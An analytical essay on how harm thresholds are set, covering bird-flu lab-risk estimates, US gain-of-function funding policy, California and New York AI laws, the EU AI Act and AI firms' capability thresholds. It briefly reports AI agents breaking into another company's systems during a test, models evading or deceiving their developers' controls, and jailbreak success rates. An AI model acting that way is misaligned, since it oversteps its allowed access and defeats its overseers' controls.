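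Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from American records of accidents at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. There were four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Simulations of an outbreak suggested a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic, so each laboratory had between a 0.01% and about a 0.1% chance of causing one each year. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. With a world population of about seven billion at the time, they estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

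The paper puts deaths in the smallest pandemic at 2 million, but this seems to be a mistake. Its lowest inputs multiply to about 17 million, and only a figure near that gives 2,000 expected deaths. An estimate based on records from one federal institute's laboratories was higher, at between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier started from the same accident records but estimated that a worker in his own facility, which ten people could enter, would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. That is about one forty-millionth of the risk Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated. The table shows where the difference comes from and gives their objections from *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

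| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, of which the records show none, and counts per worker | 14 | He left out the bacterial infections but kept the years of bacterial work |
| Airtight cabinets, extra training, working in pairs | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Many workers in the accident records already had vaccines |
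| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Many workers in the records already had prompt treatment |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine after exposure | 100 | It works only if someone notices the exposure |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | The experiments were supposed to show what might spread in people |

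The two factors of 100 matter most, and both depend on somebody noticing the accident. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed, so the worker takes no drugs and goes home as usual. Leaving aside the vaccine's small effect on shedding, the two measures together could then reduce the chance of spread by at most a factor of ten, even if they worked perfectly in the other nine cases. Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years would fall to about 33 million.

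In 2014 the American public health agency, the CDC, had three incidents in which dangerous material left a high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was safe. A quarantine rule at the laboratory that sends such material does not protect people at the laboratory that receives it, who don't know it is dangerous.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also pointed out that Fouchier's doubts about whether ferret results apply to people weaken the case for his research. If only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains are dangerous to people, the risk falls to a quarter of their estimate, but health authorities who watch for the same mutations in wild viruses will be responding to harmless strains three times out of four.

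In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier (2015) agreed that the factor of ten for safety measures was an assumption that needed more analysis. He accepted that some bird flu viruses have no readily available vaccine and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from stealing a virus. But he noted that these objections apply equally to research on natural pathogens, which hardly anyone wants to stop. He had also questioned the death toll, because doctors may never test people with mild H5N1, but he didn't offer his own figure.

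Lipsitch and Inglesby make the stronger case, mainly because several of Fouchier's reductions in the estimated risk assume that the safety system works. They also cite a warning from the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues that when a model gives a tiny probability, the chance that the model is wrong may be much larger. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's model is wrong and that the true risk is one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years, the lowest figure in Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. The overall risk is then at least one in 10 million a year, about 3,300 times what Fouchier calculated. Lipsitch and Inglesby's own range is imprecise, though, since its top is 700 times its bottom.

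These conflicting estimates are a serious problem for a threshold stated in expected deaths. Even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, Fouchier's probability would imply only about one expected death every 24 years. Whether a legislature set the limit at one expected death a year or at 1,000, the laboratory would pass on his figures and fail on Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Who supplies the estimates would therefore matter more than where the limit is set. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted assessors with no personal stake in the outcome, which would rule out Fouchier, who was defending his own research.

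The government commissioned an independent assessment from a company called Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the assessment put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in such research in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%. This range covers a whole country's research rather than one laboratory's, but it is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. The highest figure is still 50 times the lowest. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific called for more basic research on biosafety.

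### From the 2017 framework to the 2025 order

In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began to review risky proposals one by one. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* quotes the new criterion, which required special review if making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent would produce one that was both "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent". Naturally occurring pathogens did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

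The resulting virus had to meet both conditions, but a death toll is the number of people infected multiplied by the share of them who die. An engineered virus that infected 30% of humanity and killed one in 200 of those infected would kill 12 million people, yet many doctors would hesitate to call it highly virulent.

The review allowed some research to go ahead. In *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, describes two projects that had lost funding for some of their experiments under the 2014 pause. Reviewers looked at both in 2018, found no safer method that would work as well, and approved them with changes. NIH's infectious disease institute approved their funding in 2019, more than four years after the pause began. In the meantime, the scientists had used the funds for other research. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential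 Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) thought the process too secretive and wanted the government to publish each review in advance.

The 2024 policy covered research that experts could reasonably anticipate would create, transfer or use a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential". Borderline cases are often about probability. Suppose a team adapts a flu virus to grow well in cells so it can make a vaccine, and there is a 2% chance that the virus will also become more contagious. A careful scientist would know this could happen, but it isn't obvious whether a 2% chance is enough to "reasonably anticipate" it.

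On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covered work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that sought or achieved results such as making a pathogen more harmful. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and that it was unclear which rules applied in the meantime. NIH began suspending and terminating funding.

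Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is a good borderline case. It kills more than a million people a year, so a treatment-resistant strain could do great harm. But it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so an escape from a laboratory would be unlikely to cause a sudden epidemic. The pause is harder to defend for some of the other projects, which studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

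### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, came more than ten months late and replaces the 2024 policy and the older rules behind it. It prohibits federal funding for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes. The list includes making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, making immunity or treatments less effective against it, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. It also covers "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

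If research only might produce such an outcome, an independent board must check that it is not prohibited. The policy does not define "substantial risk". Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it possible but highly unlikely. The vaccine team's 2% chance could be judged either non-trivial or highly unlikely.

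The definition of harm is also loose, covering any event with "substantially negative effects" on an important system, such as public health, agriculture or the economy. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly, which a bad flu season might cause in some places. Another is lost trade in an important farm product, so research on a wheat fungus could qualify even if the fungus made nobody ill. Because the policy covers nearly any microbe that can damage a living thing, this clause has to separate the dangerous experiments from the rest.

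ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as a "single, clear standard" in place of complex and subjective ones. The policy does set a single standard, but the standard is unclear because scientists have to predict the result of an experiment, judge how likely that result is and decide how much harm would be "significant", with little guidance on any of these.

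The policy gave agencies until October 18, 2026 to establish the review board and until November 17 to issue guidance to research institutions. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to form their own review committees. The suspensions that began in 2025 stay in force until the guidance and the review process are in place. They were supposed to fill a 120-day gap, but would have lasted about 18 months even if agencies met both deadlines.

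The policy doesn't prohibit computer-only research unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of officials will instead monitor the use of AI in biology.

### Broad terms and narrow ones

Many scientists fear the wording will stop useful work. According to Huxiu, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that banning research on detecting, preventing and treating illness carries its own risk, and that the government should spend more on safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

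The penalties make this fear reasonable. A scientist who fails to recognise and report that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous gain-of-function research can lose federal funding for up to five years. There is no such penalty for abandoning a harmless experiment that might have led to a tuberculosis drug. A vague rule creates many borderline cases, and a cautious scientist will therefore avoid them.

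Defenders of broad wording usually argue that narrow rules are easy to avoid. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, so a laboratory could have used federal money to make a different one more contagious. Lists also go out of date, and the next pandemic may come from a virus that nobody has named yet. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the new approach as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of research. An exact probability threshold would create a different loophole, since applicants could skew their estimates to fit it. The dispute over ferrets shows how much an estimate can depend on who makes it.

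Both sides have a point, but officials could make the policy clearer without going back to a list. They could publish worked examples, including some tuberculosis experiments they would allow and some they would not. The ban on recreating extinct pathogens is already fairly precise and would be hard to avoid by switching techniques. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. This seems right, since so much depends on how the new board interprets it. AI companies face a similar choice when they define the abilities that make a model too dangerous to release.

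### Withholding money

All these rules work mainly through funding. Refusing a grant is a much weaker restriction than a ban, because the scientist can look for money elsewhere and does not face prison for continuing. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such research in the United States would need new legislation. A company that takes no federal money could repeat the ferret experiments without violating the policy, although separate regulations on dangerous pathogens might still apply.

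For a university, the difference is smaller. One that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field, including privately funded work, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function experiments. Losing all federal grants for five years could close a laboratory, and the policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from anyone who obtains its money by deceit.

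A government can decline to fund an experiment without showing that it might kill thousands of people, since it routinely turns down safe and useful proposals for lack of money. It needs a better reason to cut off a laboratory's other grants, and a better one still to forbid work it doesn't fund. The phrase "significant negative societal consequences" may be precise enough for deciding whether to fund an experiment, but it would be a poor basis for a criminal law.

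## Casualty figures in American AI laws and the European Union's alternative

The American ban on funding dangerous pathogen research depends on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences", which has no numerical threshold. State AI laws do have one. California and New York both count an AI incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Over about two years of redrafting, legislators made the definition more precise but dropped a proposed ban on dangerous releases. The European Union defines the danger without figures, but its officials can take a model off the market.

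### From mass casualties to 50 people

The first of these bills was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and it aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a crime that a model committed with limited human oversight, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether, for example, 30 deaths were enough.

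Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's scope threshold rather than its level of harm. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. A July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), describes a version whose threshold was death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 people and required the harm to come from a single incident. Newsom signed it on September 29.

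New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found that the two laws now define catastrophic risk identically. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up a bill on frontier models, SB 315.

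### Where the numbers came from

California's legislators explained some of their numbers carefully. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes Wiener's reasons for the figure of 10²⁶ operations. The largest models at the time had probably used about 10²⁵, and tests of those models showed warning signs but not yet the dangerous abilities themselves, so it seemed prudent to start testing at the next step up. President Biden's executive order on AI also used 10²⁶. When SB 53 gained a revenue threshold of $100 million in 2025, the Assembly committee noted that the AI company Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure. (The final law uses $500 million.)

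All these figures determine which companies the law covers. The committees said much less about how much harm makes a catastrophe. The Senate committee called the level of "potential carnage" in SB 1047 "substantial". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that supported the bill, wanted to remove the $500 million figure, which it called "remarkably high" and extremely hard for developers to assess in preliminary testing. The Legislature kept the figure in SB 1047 and doubled it in SB 53.

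In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the figures of 100 people and $1 billion as a high threshold that captures only "the most dire situations". That justifies a large number but not 100 in particular. The committee's September analysis of the final bill gives no reason for 50 people, for $1 billion or for the change from 100. It lists many ways in which the bill had been narrowed to meet opponents' concerns but omits the halving of the number of people, which broadened the bill.

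A threshold near 50 casualties is easy to defend because it excludes most traffic accidents and includes a bad terrorist attack, but 30 or 200 would do the same. Choosing among these figures arbitrarily is harmless when the law only requires a company to publish documents. A legislature that used the same figure to ban a product should give the product's makers a better explanation.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

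Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. The law does not define "material" or "materially", and it attaches no probability to the risk. Britain's safety regulator, by contrast, gave a frequency of one in 5,000 per year for an industrial accident that kills 50 people.

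This omission matters more than the difference between a threshold of 50 people and one of 100. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance each year that its model will help someone kill 4,000 people with a pathogen. The company might call that risk material because the expected toll is 40 deaths a year, or immaterial because the attack will probably never happen. It would face the same choice if the threshold were 100 or even 1,000 people.

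"Materially contribute" is a fairly loose test of causation. A model can contribute to an attack even if the attacker also needed a laboratory, an accomplice and luck. New York's earlier version was stricter. According to Gluck, it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in it. A deliberate attack by a stranger would often not have counted as a probable consequence.

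The harm must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The committee did explain this list. A state-appointed group of experts had advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. The committee wrote that a search engine can direct someone to papers about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the information and guide the person through making such a pathogen.

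One of the exclusions follows the same reasoning. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A company can therefore cite a textbook in its defense, but not a rival's chatbot. This limit makes sense in a disclosure law, since otherwise every company could excuse itself by citing the others. It would be harder to justify in a ban, because stopping one model prevents few deaths if another gives the same help.

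The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A cyberattack could therefore cut a bank's market value by $5 billion and still fall below the threshold if it destroyed or stole no more than $1 billion of property.

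### Test cases

Suppose a model acting without human oversight hacks a chemical plant and releases a gas that seriously injures 51 people, all of whom survive. This attack would exceed SB 53's threshold. Now suppose a gang sets a model loose on ten hospitals over several months, killing 40 people in each attack and 400 in total. If no single attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, the attacks would fall below the threshold unless a court treated them as one incident.

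The July draft would have reversed both results. It would have excluded the gas leak, because fewer than 100 people were injured, and covered the hospital attacks as a scheme that killed 400. An earlier version of SB 1047 also let related incidents count together, covering harm from cyberattacks "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

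The single-incident rule keeps thousands of small, unconnected frauds from counting together as a catastrophe, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But "scheme, or course of conduct" would also have excluded most of those frauds, while including a campaign by one attacker. A company that foresees attacks killing 40 people would probably also foresee one killing 60, so the gap may be smaller than the example suggests.

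California's threshold of $1 billion or 50 people works out to $20 million per casualty. The US Department of Transportation, which has to decide how much to spend on safer roads, valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. At that rate, $1 billion is equivalent to about 73 deaths, so the two halves of the threshold are roughly in line if all 50 casualties are deaths.

SB 53 sets one threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured and another at more than $1 billion in property damage. In dollar terms, the two are far apart if everyone survives, because the law counts a serious injury the same as a death. The Department of Transportation values preventing an injury it classes as "serious" at about a tenth of a life, so 51 of them come to about $73 million. A cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of property would be about 12 times as costly by this method, yet only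 the injuries would pass a threshold. The law also doesn't combine the two kinds of harm, so an incident that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would pass neither threshold.

The July draft implied a rate of $10 million per casualty, which is below the official value of a life. Halving the casualty threshold doubled that rate, which suggests that nobody was aiming for a consistent one. The rate will also fall in real terms because SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold.

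The list of pathways can exclude much larger harms. Suppose a hacker asks a model for help at each step of an attack on a power grid, and 300 people die in the blackout. The attack does not fit the clause on cyberattacks because a human directed it throughout, and the model did not evade anyone's control. The July draft would have covered the attack, since it included models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. SB 1047 would probably have covered it too, if the model had given precise instructions and 300 deaths counted as mass casualties.

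Conventional explosives are another gap. If a model helped someone design a bomb that killed 300 people in a stadium, no pathway in SB 53 would apply, because the weapon was not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Only SB 1047's clause on other grave harms might have covered the attack. That clause was vague, but it kept the definition from excluding a mass killing because of the weapon used.

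### Disclosure and the power to stop a release

SB 53 does not forbid a company to release a model, even when a risk clearly meets the law's definition. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of the risks from using its models internally. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If it breaks these rules, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

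SB 1047 was much stronger. The version the Senate committee considered in April 2024 would have barred a company from starting to train a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use it to cause a critical harm. A court could have ordered the company to delete the model after actual harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The version the Legislature passed dropped the ban on training and did not mention deletion. But it still would have prohibited release, and most other uses, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

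The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would similarly have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban. Gluck notes that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. A company meets this condition by filing the statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

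| Version | Number of people | Damage | Ban on dangerous releases? | Maximum penalty for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Yes | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | No | Not yet specified |
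| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

California had moved far from a ban by the July draft of SB 53, which would have required a company to publish its reasons for releasing a model if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. The final law does not include this requirement.

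SB 53 could still restrict a release indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If a company has promised not to release a model that can help novices make biological weapons, releasing one would be a violation. But the company wrote the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The million-dollar penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. New York's law is somewhat stronger here because it also lets the attorney general seek an injunction.

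The figure of 50 has little practical effect. Each company chooses its own tests for whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and a model that could help kill 50 people with a pathogen could probably help kill 5,000. Developers must also report some incidents that do much less harm, such as a loss of control over a frontier model that injures one person. Even if nobody is hurt, they must report a model that deceives them outside a test to get around their controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

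California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The law does not require a similar review of its 50-person and $1 billion thresholds.

### The European Union's definition in words

The EU's AI Act has no casualty figure. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products and services that other companies build on a model.

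This definition has no single-incident rule, so the ten hospital attacks could count together. It also has no closed list of pathways, so it could cover the hacker's attack on the power grid and perhaps the stadium bomb. It is less certain to cover the gas leak that injured 51 people, because one local accident may not show that a risk can spread at scale. The definition can also cover harms that kill nobody, such as large-scale violations of privacy. That breadth helps in deciding what companies should study but makes it harder to predict when officials will intervene.

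Under Article 93 of the act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

The Commission may make such a request "where necessary and appropriate". To require a company to reduce a risk, which is a gentler measure, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". As the article is written, that condition does not apply to withdrawal or recall. It would be strange if officials needed less evidence to remove a model than to demand better safeguards. EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably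 expect strong evidence for a recall, but the article does not specify how strong.

Under the act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model, if necessary by accessing its source code. Before requesting a measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and it can make any commitments the company offers legally binding. The company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

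A company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so this is not a licensing system. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off. Nobody can recall published weights, so for those models the Commission would have to act before release.

### Risk criteria that companies write

The Commission has not set a casualty figure of its own. In July 2025 it published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write down and justify their own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. These criteria normally define levels of risk by what a model can do. The levels must be measurable, at least one must be beyond what the current model has reached, and the company must allow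 a safety margin. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria.

This commitment is stronger than California's duty to describe a process because it includes a promise to stop. But each company still decides what would make it stop, as in the frameworks that AI companies had already written voluntarily. Two companies could set very different limits for help with biological weapons and both follow the code, if each could justify its choice. The Commission can question a weak justification, but it would then have to explain why a risk the company accepted is too high, and the act contains no figure it could cite.

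The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including fines and recalls, began only on August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The recall power is four months old, so the Commission has had little time to show what it considers "necessary and appropriate".

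### Exact numbers and mild duties

The laws now in force or awaiting their start dates attach exact casualty figures to the milder duties. California and New York specify 50 people and $1 billion but require mainly documents and reports. EU law specifies no number of deaths, yet it lets the EU remove a model from a market of about 450 million people. Similarly, American nuclear law uses detailed radiation levels to determine when victims can win compensation more easily, but it bases the power to shut down a reactor on the undefined phrase "adequate protection".

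The original RAISE Act shows that legislators can include a numerical threshold in a ban. It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. But it didn't specify how probable the harm had to be before the risk became unreasonable, so companies would have had to guess. The exact figures would therefore have made the ban look more predictable than it was.

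Political pressure explains part of the pattern. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that amendments removed SB 53's independent audits and cut its maximum penalty by nine-tenths to address opponents' concerns. Companies have more reason to fight a power to block their products than a number in a definition. An exact figure is also easier to accept when little depends on it. If 50 is the wrong number, a disclosure law will lead some companies to write a few unnecessary pages or leave out a risk they should have described, whereas a ban may block a useful model or allow a dangerous one.

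One reasonable argument for keeping strong powers flexible is that officials cannot list every way a model might cause a disaster, as SB 53's treatment of the power grid attack shows. But a law could cover any mass-casualty event, however caused, and still require officials to show that a release would raise the yearly chance of one by at least, say, one in 1,000. Neither California nor the EU has set such a threshold. A company that estimated a 1% yearly chance of 4,000 deaths could legally release its model in California after publishing a summary of the assessment, while in Europe it would have to wait and see whether the Commission objected. A draft federal bill now uses California's figures for a power to block models, where the lack of a probability threshold would matter much more.

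## How AI companies turn a level of harm into a test

An example can assume a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 4,000 people, but nobody can measure that chance before an attack happens, and afterward it is too late to prevent it. A company that wants to act beforehand has to choose something it can observe now and argue that it indicates the danger. Most large AI developers have chosen what a model can do in tests.

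### From deaths to test scores

The reasoning has five steps. A company picks a level of harm it wants to prevent, such as thousands of deaths. It describes a threat scenario, such as a small group making a known virus and releasing it in an airport. It asks which ability in a model would make the scenario much more likely, and that ability becomes the capability threshold. It then builds tests for the ability and chooses a score that counts as a warning. Finally, it decides what to do with a model that reaches the score.

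A mistake at any step can make the whole test invalid, even if the other steps are sound. If a company uses exam questions to test whether a model can help someone work with a virus, a model could score 95% and still be useless to a person whose cell cultures keep dying, while another could fail the exam but be very good at working out what killed them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI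 tracks a risk this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, but it could exclude a danger simply because nobody has invented a test for it.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI has publicly taken one model through all five steps. A model reaches the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

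Test scores had been rising quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that one OpenAI model scored 27% in August 2025, and another scored 76% that November, on an exercise in which a model has to break into deliberately vulnerable systems. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

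OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, disclosed that OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI acted partly because of the test results and partly because its agents had recently broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test, although Astra was not involved.

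By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data. So the company built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in browser software. Astra did far better than the previous model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

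The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, but the experts' tests covered one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that a model able to defeat those two could defeat many others. That inference seems reasonable, but a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have insisted on testing ten more systems first.

OpenAI also needed less evidence to begin restricting its work than to apply the label. It tightened security when it could not rule out the danger, and made the formal finding more than three weeks later. A lower standard of evidence is sensible when the first step imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, as extra security for a few weeks usually is.

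OpenAI released Astra despite the finding because it concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. If an attacker's tries were independent, an 8.5% success rate would give ten tries a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. Still, the decision to release depended on how well those defences work together, which is harder to measure than whether Astra can break into a browser.

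*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, criticized OpenAI for not yet specifying how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The company would therefore have to decide much of what a Critical model requires when it already had one. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This makes the standard depend partly on the least careful competitor.

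### Two definitions of catastrophe and one test

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written for legal purposes, follows California's SB 53 and covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The company's own definition of severe harm requires "thousands" of casualties or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. If those phrases mean at least 2,000 casualties and at least $200 billion, OpenAI's thresholds are at least 40 times as high for casualties and 200 times as high for damage. On that reading, OpenAI's definition treats one casualty as equivalent to $100 million in damage, compared with $20 million in California's law.

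The top cyber tier in the legal document has almost exactly the same wording as the Critical threshold, even though the legal document uses a lower level of harm. A lower level should lead to a stricter test, because a model can probably help someone kill 51 people well before it can help kill 2,000. The document also contains lower tiers, and OpenAI may apply safeguards to those. But it does not derive any tier from a number of deaths, and changing 50 to 500 would not obviously alter any of the tests.

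The legal document states that OpenAI considers both the scale and the probability of harm when it decides whether to accept a risk, but the document gives no maximum acceptable probability. Whether a model has reached a tier depends partly on scores that OpenAI chose beforehand and partly on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

### Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than a statutory one, and gives examples such as threats to human existence. Anthropic handles California's figures in separate documents.

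The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The policy's benchmark of harm for this higher threshold is an event with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths, about 300,000 times California's figure.

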